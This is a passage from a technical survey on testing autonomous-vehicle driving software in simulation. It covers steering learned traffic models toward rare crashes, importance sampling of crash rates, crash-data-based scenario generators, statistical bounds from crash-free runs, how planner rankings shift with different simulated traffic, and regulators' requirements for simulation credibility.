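Hand-written decisions give testers the most control. *A Hierarchical Pedestrian Behavior Model to Generate Realistic Human Behavior* (Larter, Queiroz and colleagues, 2022) uses behaviour trees, which work through conditions such as "the signal is green" until they reach an action. A social force model then moves the pedestrian. Testers can make a pedestrian ignore a red light, or adjust its speed so that it is certain to meet the car. The model matched at least 98% of real pedestrians' decisions and stayed within 1.36 metres of their paths on average. However, it was given each person's route, and the researchers had built the trees to reproduce people in the same two datasets. The figures therefore measure how well the rules describe known behaviour rather than predict new behaviour.

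Engineers could also combine the approaches, using a token model for the traffic and a cognitive model for the person at the crossing. Philion and colleagues designed Trajeglish to work alongside road users controlled from outside the model, so it could run with such a pedestrian. Its simulated drivers would have to respond to someone who runs or steps back in ways that were rare in its training data, and engineers would need to check those responses too. A useful first step would be to repeat the zebra-crossing test with a pedestrian generated by a token model, which neither of the 2026 studies included.

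## Generating rare and dangerous situations

Suppose that a tested vehicle crashes in one of every 100,000 simulated runs. The simplest way to measure this rate, $\mu$, is to let the traffic model run freely $n$ times and count the crashes. The standard error of the result, as a fraction of the rate itself, is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}}$$

Achieving an error of 10% therefore takes ten million runs, which would contain about 100 crashes. SMART needs 0.28 seconds to simulate eight seconds of traffic, so the runs would take about a month on one graphics processor, not counting the driving software's own computing time. Engineers would have to repeat the runs for every new release of the driving software.

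*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) reports that a rule-based tested vehicle had 276 accidents in five million runs of 400 metres each, or 5.5 per 100,000 runs. In another five million runs among SUMO's traffic, the vehicle had none, because SUMO's designers built it to simulate traffic without accidents.

Testers who can't afford millions of runs have to steer the simulated road users toward danger.

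### Giving road users a destination

Ahmadi and colleagues steer RLFTSim by giving each road user a target point. After training the model for realism, they fine-tune it again with these targets, adding a bonus for reaching them to the realism reward.

If a simulated car never happens to turn left during training, the model never receives the bonus for reaching a destination on the left, so it can't learn from that bonus how to get there. The researchers therefore generate several rollouts of a scene, pick the most realistic one, and use the final positions of its road users as new training goals. This gives the model examples of goals it can reach and the movements that lead to them.

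The experiments tested two ways of giving the network a destination, either adding its coordinates to the road user's data or marking the nearest piece of road. They also tested two conditions for the bonus, either passing within 2 metres of the destination at any time or finishing there. In the table, a miss means that a road user never passed within 2 metres of the destination.

| Destination given as | Bonus for | Misses | Realism score |
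|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.6% | 0.7830 |
| Coordinates | Passing | 10.5% | 0.7776 |
| Coordinates | Finishing | 15.0% | 0.7774 |
| Marked road piece | Passing | 9.2% | 0.7819 |
| Marked road piece | Finishing | 13.4% | 0.7827 |

The version with the fewest misses scored 0.0011 lower on realism, a loss of less than half of what reinforcement learning had added. But this test is easy because the destinations are the places where the recorded road users went, so even a model that isn't given destinations reaches most of them. A tester usually wants a road user to do something other than what was recorded, and the steered versions were less reliable in the earlier test with hand-picked alternatives.

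Setting a simulated car's destination does not control when it moves. If a tester gives an oncoming car a destination that requires a left turn across the tested vehicle's path, the car may wait until the vehicle has passed.

### Sketches, codes and sentences

Fine-tuning a whole model for each new kind of control is expensive. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ECoSim*, leave SMART's parameters frozen and add small modules between its layers. A module turns the tester's instruction into a list of numbers $z$, then rescales and shifts the network's internal values $h$:

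$$h'=\gamma(z)\odot h+\beta(z)$$

At the start of training, $\gamma$ is close to 1 and $\beta$ is close to 0, so the modified model behaves almost exactly like the original. Training then changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ only as much as needed to follow the instructions.

The instruction can be a sketch of a few waypoints, a code that summarises a style of movement such as yielding or merging, or a sentence. With 1% of the available training examples, sketches and codes brought SMART's rollouts up to 83% closer to the recorded paths and raised the realism score by 0.02 to 0.03. The instructions in this test came from the recorded future and contained much of what the model had to predict, so the higher score does not mean the traffic became more lifelike.

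ECoSim can also search for rare behaviour directly. It finds recorded movements to which SMART assigns a low probability and transfers their codes to road users in similar surroundings. Some of these movements are probably tracking errors, which also tend to receive low probabilities.

Sentences gave weaker control than sketches, because "turn left at the intersection" doesn't specify a path or a speed. ProSim, a 2024 traffic model by Tan, Ivanovic and colleagues, learned to follow written prompts during its main training, from a large collection of recorded movements with written descriptions. ECoSim added its modules to a version of ProSim trained without prompts, and 1% of the examples was enough to match the original ProSim on sketches and beat it on text.

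Steering of this kind produces a chosen situation but doesn't show how often it would occur without steering. So if a planner fails in 30 of 100 staged left turns, the fault might be serious or might matter only once in a decade.

### Weighting dangerous runs

Importance sampling recovers the ordinary crash rate from steered runs. Let $p$ be the ordinary traffic model and $q$ a more dangerous version of it. Engineers sample from $q$ and give each crash a weight equal to the probability of the run under $p$ divided by its probability under $q$. The weights correct for the steering exactly, on average:

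$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[x\text{ crashes}]=\sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf 1[x\text{ crashes}]=\mu$$

A token model suits this method because it gives every token a probability. The weight of a rollout is the product of the ratios for all the tokens drawn, and the estimate is the average weighted crash:

$$w=\prod_{t}\prod_{j}\frac{p(a_t^{j}\mid\text{past})}{q(a_t^{j}\mid\text{past})},\qquad \hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathbf 1[\text{run } i\text{ crashes}]$$

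Here $a_t^j$ is the token of simulated road user $j$ at step $t$. The product omits the tested vehicle's probabilities, which cancel because its software is the same in both cases, so engineers don't need to know them.

The dangerous version of the model must be able to produce every crash that the ordinary version can. The weights must also be computed from the probabilities the simulator actually uses. If the simulator samples only from the 48 most probable tokens at each step, any run that contains a token outside those 48 has a weight of zero.

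As an example, suppose that a van in the next lane cuts in with a probability of 1%, that the tested vehicle then crashes in a tenth of cases, and that it never crashes otherwise. The crash rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would contain about one crash. If engineers raise the probability of cutting in to 50%, 1,000 runs contain about 50 crashes, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is

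$$\frac{50\times0.02}{1000}=0.001$$

which is the right answer, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need some 53,000 runs to do as well.

### Why long products go wrong

The van made one unusual choice. Now suppose that a model has a 10% chance of an aggressive token at every draw, and that engineers double it to 20% throughout. Each aggressive token multiplies the weight by 0.5 and each other token by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. These are mild factors, but the spread of the weights grows with every draw. The average squared weight is

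$$\left(\frac{0.1^2}{0.2}+\frac{0.9^2}{0.8}\right)^{m}=1.0625^{\,m}$$

after $m$ draws. A common rule of thumb divides the number of runs by this figure to find how many unweighted runs they are worth. For one road user over 16 half-second steps the figure is 2.6, so 1,000 runs are worth about 380. For ten road users it is about 16,000, and 1,000 runs are worth less than one.

In the second case, a typical weight is about 0.0008, but the average is exactly 1 because a few very rare runs carry nearly all the weight. Until one of these runs appears in the sample, the estimate is usually too low and looks more precise than it is. Real scenes can have far more variables than this. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) counts more than 1,400 in a 20-second overtaking manoeuvre with only a few cars.

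Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid most of the problem by very rarely steering any car. They simulate motorway traffic in which each car picks one of 33 manoeuvres every second, with probabilities based on counts from recordings made in Michigan. For each car, they multiply the ordinary probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the tested vehicle, then add up the results. They steer only the car with the highest total, and only when that total exceeds a threshold.

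Even then, the car's next manoeuvre is drawn from the ordinary probabilities a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. So $q$ is at least $\varepsilon p$, and each ratio $p/q$ is at most $1/\varepsilon$. With the recommended $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, one steered choice can at most double a run's weight.

The steering changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested vehicle, or one or two per 400-metre run. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 87,400 steered runs instead of 44 million ordinary ones for a rule-based vehicle, and 23,200 instead of 141 million for a vehicle trained by reinforcement learning. For the second vehicle, the weighted rates of all five crash types matched those from ordinary sampling to within the test's precision.

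That vehicle crashed in 4.6% of steered runs, but its ordinary rate was one crash per 1.54 million miles. The average crash in the steered runs therefore had a weight of about 3.5 millionths.

To estimate which manoeuvres lead to crashes, Feng and colleagues had to guess how the tested vehicle would respond, so they used simple rule-based drivers as stand-ins. A poor guess makes the test slower but doesn't bias the result. Their probabilities came from tables, not a transformer, but the weights would work the same way for SMART. A goal-steered model could serve as $q$ if engineers switched it on for only one road user and a few steps.

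### Crashes that are only artefacts

Even well-behaved weights recover only the crash rate of the traffic model. If the model's crashes are unrealistic, a precise estimate of that rate does not measure the crash risk on real roads.

There are good reasons to distrust the collisions these models generate. When SMART controls all the road users, its collision rate is about 6% in nine-second scenes, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Human drivers crash about once in a million miles, so at 10 metres per second, SMART's rate is roughly a million times too high. Some of the collisions may copy overlapping boxes in the recordings and others are probably prediction errors, neither of which shows how people crash.

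Ordinary logs can't correct this because they contain almost no crashes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulating the Unseen* that even SHRP 2, a huge American study of everyday driving, captured only one to two thousand, most of them minor. They add that simulators usually vary hazards independently, so a slippery road, a late reaction and poor visibility seldom coincide as they do in real accidents.

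Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, try to learn from crash data which configurations are dangerous. Their crashes are synthetic, despite the title. For motorways, they took lane-changing cars from highD, a set of recordings from German motorways, and paired each with a nearby car recorded at a different time, so that the two appeared to collide. For junctions, they ran a traffic model until its road users crashed. This gave 7,000 examples each of frontal impacts, left sideswipes and right sideswipes in both settings.

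A small network compresses the relative position, heading and speeds of the two vehicles in each example into five numbers. These numbers separate the three crash types almost perfectly into groups. During a simulation, the method, called CRAG, checks for a vehicle already close to one of these groups. It then adjusts the traffic model's parameters slightly, over up to 30 steps, until the predicted outcome moves toward the chosen type of crash. The comparison method picks the most dangerous of the paths that the unmodified model predicts.

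| Intended crash | Motorway, comparison | Motorway, CRAG | Junction, comparison | Junction, CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left sideswipe | 1.2% | 14.7% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Right sideswipe | 0.7% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Frontal impact | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

The figures are the share of runs that ended in the intended type of crash. CRAG was much better at producing sideswipes, but worse at producing frontal impacts on motorways. The vehicles' positions at impact mostly matched the training examples more closely than before. Those examples were synthetic, so the results are evidence that CRAG can control the crashes it generates, but not that the crashes are realistic.

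### Learning from real crashes

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, use real ones. Their system, CrashSim, draws on vehicle paths reconstructed from SHRP 2 crashes and near-crashes, and on US government statistics about how often each type of crash occurs. There are too few examples to train a traffic model on, so CrashSim looks up a suitable one for each scene:

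1. A vision-language model studies an ordinary scene from the nuScenes dataset and picks a vehicle that could plausibly come into conflict with the tested vehicle.
2. The system searches its crash library for a case with a similar type of conflict and similar motion.
3. It takes the turns and speed changes from the last six seconds of that case and applies them from the chosen vehicle's current position.
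4. A diffusion model generates paths for all the surrounding vehicles, with guidance that keeps the chosen one close to the borrowed motion and its timing.

The timing matters because drivers in real crashes usually notice the danger and brake. The vehicles generated by two earlier methods, Strive and LD-scene, mostly kept accelerating into the tested vehicle. Emergency reactions such as hard braking took up 32% of the sequence leading to the crash in the real cases, compared with 22% in CrashSim's and 12% in CrashSim's without the crash library. The guidance explicitly rewards the right timing, so some of this agreement is built in.

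The mix of crash types was also fairly close to the real one. The total variation distance between the two mixes, which is the share of crashes that would have to change type for them to match, was 0.093. It rose to 0.281 without the vision-language model.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five planners on it. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the best and worst planners differed by 0.08 on ordinary nuScenes scenes and by 0.58 on nuCrash. Dangerous scenes therefore reveal differences between planners that perform similarly in everyday traffic. But CrashSim generated the scenes around the recorded car's path and then stored them as a fixed set. If the other vehicles don't react when a planner drives differently, some of the collisions will be false, as they are when recorded traffic is replayed. The researchers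 list more reactive traffic as future work.

### Matching the crash rate of a real place

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) starts from the statistics of one busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded every vehicle's path there, and police reports described the crashes from 2016 to 2020.

NeuralNDE is an autoregressive simulator in which a transformer predicts the next movements of all the vehicles as a normal distribution rather than as tokens. On its own, the transformer produces far too many crashes. When the predicted movements would bring two vehicles into conflict, a second network therefore usually changes them to safe ones. The simulator keeps the dangerous movements with a certain probability, which the researchers tuned so that the simulated crashes match the real ones.

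Over about 15,000 simulated hours, the simulator had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. Yan and colleagues had tuned the simulator to match the crash rate and the mix of crash types, so the agreement on these shows that the tuning worked, not that the model can predict crashes. Crash severity and the distances and times between vehicles in near misses also closely resembled the real data. This is better evidence, because they don't list these among the measures they tuned the simulator to match.

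The method needs years of crash reports from each location, and a new junction may have none. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) instead tunes the frequency of human errors. Each kind of error contributes to several types of crash, in proportions taken from studies of accident causes. An optimiser finds the error rates that bring the simulated frequency of each crash type as close as possible to the real one. The researchers assume that crashes increase in proportion to the rate of the error that causes them. This holds only for small changes, so they simulate again and repeat the calculation several times.

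Simulated drivers' errors are useful because engineers can transfer them to other roads. But different combinations of errors can produce the same crash statistics, so closely matching real crash statistics doesn't prove that simulated drivers fail for the same reasons as real drivers.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A common objection is that dangerous scenes can be unfair. If a search algorithm is allowed to do anything to cause a crash, it can make a car swerve into the tested vehicle at the last moment. The resulting failure doesn't help engineers improve the software.

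One option is to count only collisions that were the tested vehicle's fault. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports that when SMART drove one car among replayed traffic, it collided in 4.4% of scenes but was at fault in only 1.6%. Rules about fault are crude, though. A driver who hits the vehicle ahead is normally considered at fault, even if that vehicle cut in with almost no room. The paper's best self-play drivers were at fault in about 0.7% of ordinary scenes and 2.1% to 2.8% of the 200 hardest ones. In some of those collisions, according to the paper, a replayed car had cut in so abruptly that avoiding it was almost physically impossible.

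Whether a collision can be avoided depends on the physics. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. If another car pulls out and stops 6 metres ahead, braking alone can't prevent a collision, though swerving might if the next lane is free. To keep the test fair, testers could discard such cases, or rerun each scene with an attentive reference driver and keep only those where that driver avoids the collision.

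Discarding them loses information, however, because good software can still make the collision less severe. In this example, a vehicle that starts braking after 0.2 seconds hits the other car at 6 metres per second, while one that takes 0.5 seconds hits it at 9.2. The usual measure of severity is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact, which is closely related to the risk of injury. If the two cars weigh the same and stay together after the impact, delta-v is half the speed at impact, so it is 3.0 metres per second for the vehicle that brakes sooner and 4.6 for the one that brakes later.

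Severity can change the picture considerably. In 10,000 scenes, self-play drivers trained without human data caused 213 collisions, and those trained with a little of it caused 62. The share with a delta-v above 15 miles per hour, where serious injuries become much more likely, was 23.3% in the first group and 2.0% in the second. Collisions therefore fell by about 70%, but severe ones fell from about 50 to one. (The paper also gives an average delta-v of 2.1 metres per second for the first group. That can't be right if its breakdown by severity is correct, because the breakdown implies at least 2.5.)

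Importance weights also answer the objection. A last-moment swerve that real drivers almost never make gets a tiny weight, so it barely affects the estimated crash rate, however often the search algorithm finds it. The same formula can estimate the rate of serious crashes if engineers count only those above a chosen delta-v. When engineers are looking for faults, the weights matter less than whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash, because a rare but avoidable crash may expose a mistake that the software also makes in more common situations.

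## What a simulated test shows about a real vehicle

Suppose that a new release of driving software completes 10,000 simulated runs without a collision. Its developers would like to conclude that it will rarely crash on the road. To see what that conclusion requires, let $p(s)$ be how often a starting scene $s$ occurs and $r(s)$ the chance that the software crashes in it. The crash rate $R$ is the sum of $p(s)\,r(s)$ over all scenes, so the gap between road and simulation is

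$$R_{\text{road}}-R_{\text{sim}}=\sum_s\big(p_{\text{road}}(s)-p_{\text{sim}}(s)\big)\,r_{\text{road}}(s)+\sum_s p_{\text{sim}}(s)\big(r_{\text{road}}(s)-r_{\text{sim}}(s)\big)$$

The first sum is zero if every kind of scene is as common in the test as on the road. Scenes from WOMD don't meet this condition, because Waymo chose them for their merges, turns and close encounters. The second sum is zero if, in each scene, the vehicle crashes as often among simulated road users as it would among real ones. This requires the simulated road users to respond to this particular vehicle as real people would, and to make mistakes as often as real people do.

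### What 10,000 clean runs prove

If the simulated collision rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no collision in $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of 10,000 clean runs is

$$q=1-0.05^{1/10{,}000}\approx0.0003$$

The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the simulated crash rate is below about 0.03%, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. If each eight-second run covers 80 metres, the runs cover about 500 miles in total, and a crash every 170 miles would still be within the bound. Even in a perfect simulator, the developers would need some 60 million crash-free runs to show that the software does at least as well as human drivers, who crash about once in a million miles.

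The runs are often not independent, either. With 32 rollouts per scene, 10,000 runs come from 313 scenes. If a fault appears in every rollout of a scene or in none, the bound rises from 0.03% to about 1%.

More runs tighten the bound on the simulated collision rate but don't bring that rate closer to the real one. Suppose the software cuts in too tightly in a tenth of all runs, and the simulated driver behind always brakes in time. The software could then complete a billion runs without a collision. If one real driver in a hundred is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, the collision rate on the road is 0.1% per run, more than three times the bound from the first 10,000 runs.

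### A vehicle unlike those in the logs

Traffic models learn correlations from logs of mostly human-like driving. In these logs, a car that slows down before a green light is often about to turn. A self-driving vehicle may slow down at the same place because it can't predict what a pedestrian will do. If the model treats the self-driving vehicle as a turning car, the simulated driver behind may pull out to pass.

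WOSAC can't reveal such mistakes because entrants also control the tested vehicle. In the paper that introduced the contest, Montali and colleagues suggested running the entries against driving policies that entrants don't control. Waymo would then need the entrants' software instead of the finished trajectories they now upload.

In a simpler test, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) had a model control every road user in 4,393 WOMD scenes, then repeated the scenes with the tested vehicle following its recorded path (*Beyond Simulation*). The real traffic had responded to that path, so this change should, if anything, make the other road users more realistic. The researchers called a scene confused if its realism score dropped by more than 0.05, either with or without the tested vehicle included in the score.

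| Model | Realism score | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots for realism but had more than twice as many confused scenes. In one TrafficBots scene, when the model controlled every road user, it drove the tested vehicle straight through a junction. The recorded car had stopped there for a yellow light. When the researchers made the tested vehicle stop too, the car behind drove into it.

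Schofield and colleagues attribute this to how the models were trained. TrafficBots and GUMP learned from rollouts in which they controlled every road user, so each vehicle always followed the model's output, whereas SMART learned from logged movements. The researchers then trained TrafficBots with "control dropout", in which each road user has a 10% chance of following its log during a training rollout. The share of confused scenes fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, and the realism score fell slightly, to 0.655.

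They also found that the average shift in the TrafficBots score was 68% larger for road users who had influenced the recorded car's driving than for those WOSAC normally scores. WOSAC's selection omits some of these influential road users, although they matter most in a test.

SMART's 0.6% is only partly reassuring, because the tested vehicle still followed its recorded path. In ReactSim-Bench, Zhang and colleagues changed the path as well, and SMART's road users then caused far more collisions. A learned planner proposed the new paths. The researchers used rules to discard any that stayed too close to the recording, left the road or caused too little interaction, then checked the rest by hand.

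When each model controlled everyone, CAT-K's road users caused 25 collisions across all the scenes and SMART's caused 33, a difference that could be due to chance. With outside paths, the counts were 376 and 374, so CAT-K's extra training brought no improvement in the harder case. Across different kinds of model, closeness to the recordings also did not predict good reactions. The forecaster MTR strayed further from the recordings than the diffusion model CTG when each controlled everyone (2.55 metres on average, against 1.94), but with an outside path, MTR's road users caused less than a quarter as many collisions as CTG's.

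These counts don't predict what would happen in a live test, because the tested vehicle in ReactSim-Bench keeps to its path whatever happens, while real driving software would brake or swerve to avoid some of the collisions. *AutoWorld* used live planners, and reports that a learned planner collided with other road users at a rate of 38.3% in Nexus traffic and 13.1% in AutoWorld's. Both rates are a few points higher than with the rule-based planner described earlier, but they don't distinguish collisions caused by the planner from those caused by the simulated traffic.

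Collision rates vary widely from paper to paper. *nuPlan-R* reports a rate of 1.75% when Nexus generates the traffic and a diffusion planner drives the tested vehicle. The two papers probably count collisions differently or use very different scenes.

Avoiding a collision is also weak evidence that a simulated driver responds realistically. A simulated driver who makes an emergency stop whenever the tested vehicle drifts slightly towards the next lane never hits it, but real drivers would hardly react. To judge such responses, researchers would need to know what the real driver would have done if the recorded car had driven differently, and driving logs don't contain that information. Rahmani and colleagues list "counterfactual validity under intervention" among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation had not fully addressed.

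One substitute is to have people judge the simulated reactions. *ReactDrive* (2026), which presents a model that generates driving videos, changes the tested vehicle's path and has people compare the resulting videos with those from other models. People preferred how ReactDrive's road users reacted. This is evidence that the reactions look plausible, which is easier to achieve than getting their frequency and timing right.

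A company with its own fleet could get closer to an answer by checking its traffic model against a new release's drives on public roads. In simulation, engineers could make the tested vehicle follow the paths it took on those drives, as Schofield and colleagues did with older logs. They could then check whether a traffic model trained only on logs from before the release reproduces how people responded to the new software. If it doesn't, the company will have learned this too late for that release but in time for the next.

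### The same planners in different traffic

A developer who doesn't trust the absolute crash rate may still hope that simulation ranks two versions of the software correctly. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) examined how much the ranking depends on the simulated traffic. They tested 13 planners and a replay of the recorded human driver's path in replayed traffic, among cars controlled by IDM, and in traffic generated by SMART.

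The researchers retrained the 7-million-parameter SMART on nuPlan recordings. Each run lasted 15 seconds. The nuPlan score, from 0 to 100, rewards progress, comfort and a safe distance in time from other vehicles, and drops to zero if the tested vehicle leaves the road or causes a collision. On Val14, a general set of 1,090 scenes, some of the results were:

| Driver of the tested vehicle | Replay | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
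|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO (imitation plus rules) | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| Replay of the human driver | 94 | 80 | 76 |

Nearly every planner scored lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM inflates planners' scores because its cars leave large gaps and yield early. The order of the planners hardly changes in their results, although they say that IDM distorts rankings. Of the 78 pairs of planners, one swaps places between IDM and SMART traffic on Val14, and two do on Test14-hard, a harder set of 280 scenes. A few ties also form or break. The top three planners on Val14 are within a point of each other in both kinds of traffic.

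Some of the paper's other comparisons rest on few cases. When SMART replaced IDM on Val14, imitation-trained planners lost 5.2 points on average and rule-based planners lost 2.0. But there were only two rule-based planners, and one lost four points while the other lost none.

The human driver's row shows that a lower score doesn't always mean worse driving. The recorded path earned 94 points in the traffic it came from but 76 among SMART's road users, less than several planners. It lost points because a recording can't brake for a simulated car that does something new, just as replayed traffic can't brake for new driving software. *CaRL* (2025), which introduced the planner of that name, found a similar drop, from 93.5 points in replayed traffic to 80.3 among IDM cars. The score for avoiding collisions alone fell from 98.8 to 85.6.

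A second learned traffic model produces a very different ranking. *nuPlan-R* also used Test14-hard, and its scores among IDM cars are within about a point of those from Hagedorn and colleagues. The two studies therefore have a nearly identical starting point, and what differs is mainly the learned traffic:

| Driver of the tested vehicle | IDM, Hagedorn and colleagues | SMART traffic | IDM, *nuPlan-R* | *nuPlan-R*'s diffusion traffic |
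|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| IDM as planner | 62 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| Replay of the human driver | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic but loses to it by about 8 in diffusion traffic. Each paper presents its traffic as more realistic than IDM traffic, but a developer would choose a different planner depending on which paper's results they used.

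In the last row, replacing IDM with SMART lowered the score of the human's recorded path by 5 points, but replacing it with *nuPlan-R*'s traffic raised it by 17. *nuPlan-R*'s traffic evidently leaves open the space the human used, partly because only the vehicles most involved with the tested vehicle react, while the rest repeat their logged movements. Planners that imitate human drivers tend to go where the human went, so they would benefit as well. SMART's road users drift further from the log, perhaps because the researchers always had it pick the most probable movement instead of drawing one at random. That choice also meant that each scene had only one simulated future.

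The scoring rules may add to the effect. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), some parts of the score reward staying close to the log, so they penalise a planner for leaving the human driver's path even if it drives well. That path becomes harder to follow when traffic reacts more. The paper found the same bias among ordinary IDM cars and removed it without changing the simulator.

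The choice of scenes in Test14-hard is also biased, because its designers ran PDM-Closed through 100 scenes of each type and kept the 20 in which it did worst. PDM-Closed's scores on Test14-hard therefore understate how well it compares with other planners in hard scenes generally. This bias applies equally in every kind of traffic, so it can't explain the reversal.

Hagedorn and colleagues support their choice of SMART by showing that it stays closer to the logs than IDM does, with an average deviation of 0.75 metres over eight seconds compared with 9.60 metres for IDM. But closeness to the log is a poor guide to how simulated traffic reacts, as the results for MTR and CTG showed. CaRL's lead on Test14-hard is better supported, because it beat the second-best planner by 9 points in IDM traffic and by 8 in SMART traffic, though *nuPlan-R* did not test CaRL.

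Engineers can guard against the quirks of any one traffic model by repeating their tests with several. *Driving is a Game* (2025), a paper on a planner that anticipates other drivers' responses, does this with replay, IDM and SMART. If a planner outperforms its rivals in all three, its advantage probably doesn't come from exploiting one of them. It could still come from a fault they share, such as a shortage of careless drivers.

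Planners can also adapt to the traffic they trained in. CaRL trained among IDM cars. In dense traffic where it had to change lanes, it scored 66 with IDM and 29 with SMART. Hagedorn and colleagues take this to mean that planners need more varied traffic in training. But the test had only ten scenes at that density, so a collision in one scene could lower the average by up to ten points. In light traffic, CaRL did slightly better with SMART than with IDM.

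### Checking simulation against the road

Neither Hagedorn and colleagues nor *nuPlan-R* compares simulated scores with how the same planners drive on real roads, so nobody can tell which of the two rankings is more accurate. The Ann Arbor roundabout simulator did match real crash records, but those crashes were between human drivers, and its designers had tuned it to that crash rate.

Checking a simulated crash rate against the real one would take a great deal of driving. If a vehicle crashes once in a million miles, engineers need about 100 million miles on the road to measure the rate to within 10%. They then know the real rate for that release and no longer need the simulator to estimate it. The comparison is useful only if the simulator stays accurate for later releases, which may drive differently and provoke different reactions from other road users.

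Checking the simulation against more frequent events takes fewer real miles. If the vehicle brakes hard once every 100 miles, 10,000 miles are enough for the same precision. A difference between the simulated and real rates of hard braking would be good evidence that something in the simulation is wrong. Matching rates wouldn't prove that the simulated crash rate is right, though, because a crash usually also requires somebody to fail to react.

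Engineers can drive the real vehicle through a manoeuvre on a test track, run its simulated copy through the same manoeuvre, and compare braking distances or the moment when the sensors first detect an obstacle. But the other road users on a track are usually dummies or hired drivers following a script, so the comparison gives little evidence of how members of the public would react.

The test also needs a sensible definition of failure. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated car that ran a red light and still passed, because the test checked only whether it stayed in its lane. In the study, 50 people experienced simulated drives, mostly through a virtual-reality headset. How safe a drive seemed to them depended partly on the complexity of the scene and whether they could control the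 car's speed, neither of which a lane-keeping check measures.

### What Waymo reports about its own tests

Waymo has a large simulator and a large fleet, so it is in a better position than most to make these comparisons. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company calls replayed traffic insufficient and closed-loop simulation critical. According to the post, the surrounding traffic in such a simulation reacts naturally when Waymo's software brakes or swerves. An automated "Critic" checks the millions of miles the fleet drives each week, and tens of billions of simulated miles, for problems with safety, comfort and compliance with traffic law.

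Outsiders can't check how natural the reactions are. Waymo's description of the simulator gives no figures for how often simulated drivers brake, yield or crash compared with real drivers in the same position. The number of simulated miles doesn't make up for these missing figures, for the same reason that more clean runs don't. The safety data the post cites in support of the company's approach measure the cars' performance on the road, not the simulator's accuracy. To validate the simulator, Waymo would have to publish its predictions for a release from before that release went into service, and then the results.

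Waymo's collision avoidance tests combine simulation, test tracks and driving on real roads (Waymo, 2022). The company used these tests, among other methods, before it removed the human from the driver's seat in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco, and has used them since to evaluate new releases. The tests compare its software with NIEON, a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict.

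NIEON mainly represents when a person would react. Waymo (2026) says that a newer model, ReD, also simulates how a careful, competent driver revises their view of the situation, deals with uncertainty about what others intend, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. ReD resembles a simulated road user, but its purpose is to set a standard for the tested vehicle, not to populate the streets around it.

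Comparing driving software with a reference driver in the same scene doesn't require as accurate a simulator as estimating a crash rate does. A scene that is twice as common in the test as on the road counts double for both drivers. In the last second before a collision, the person who caused the conflict also has little time to respond, so errors in the traffic model matter less.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) covers urgent conflicts that other road users start, but a self-driving vehicle may also cause a conflict itself by stopping for no clear reason. Whether that leads to a crash depends on how the people behind it react, so Waymo still needs simulated traffic that responds correctly to unusual driving.

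### What regulators require

Vehicle regulators accept simulation as evidence but ask manufacturers to show that it is credible. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver's supervision. It allows simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to stage on a track or a public road. The manufacturer must show that the results correlate with physical tests, and simulation can't replace the prescribed track tests.

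The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles are more detailed. A manufacturer has to show what its simulation tools can and can't do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether the data and algorithms behind them are sound, whether its staff have the skills to use the tools, and whether the tools suit the roads and conditions in question. UN guidelines on testing automated driving contain much the same list. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader global regulation on automated driving systems that also makes the manufacturer responsible for showing that its simulation is credible.

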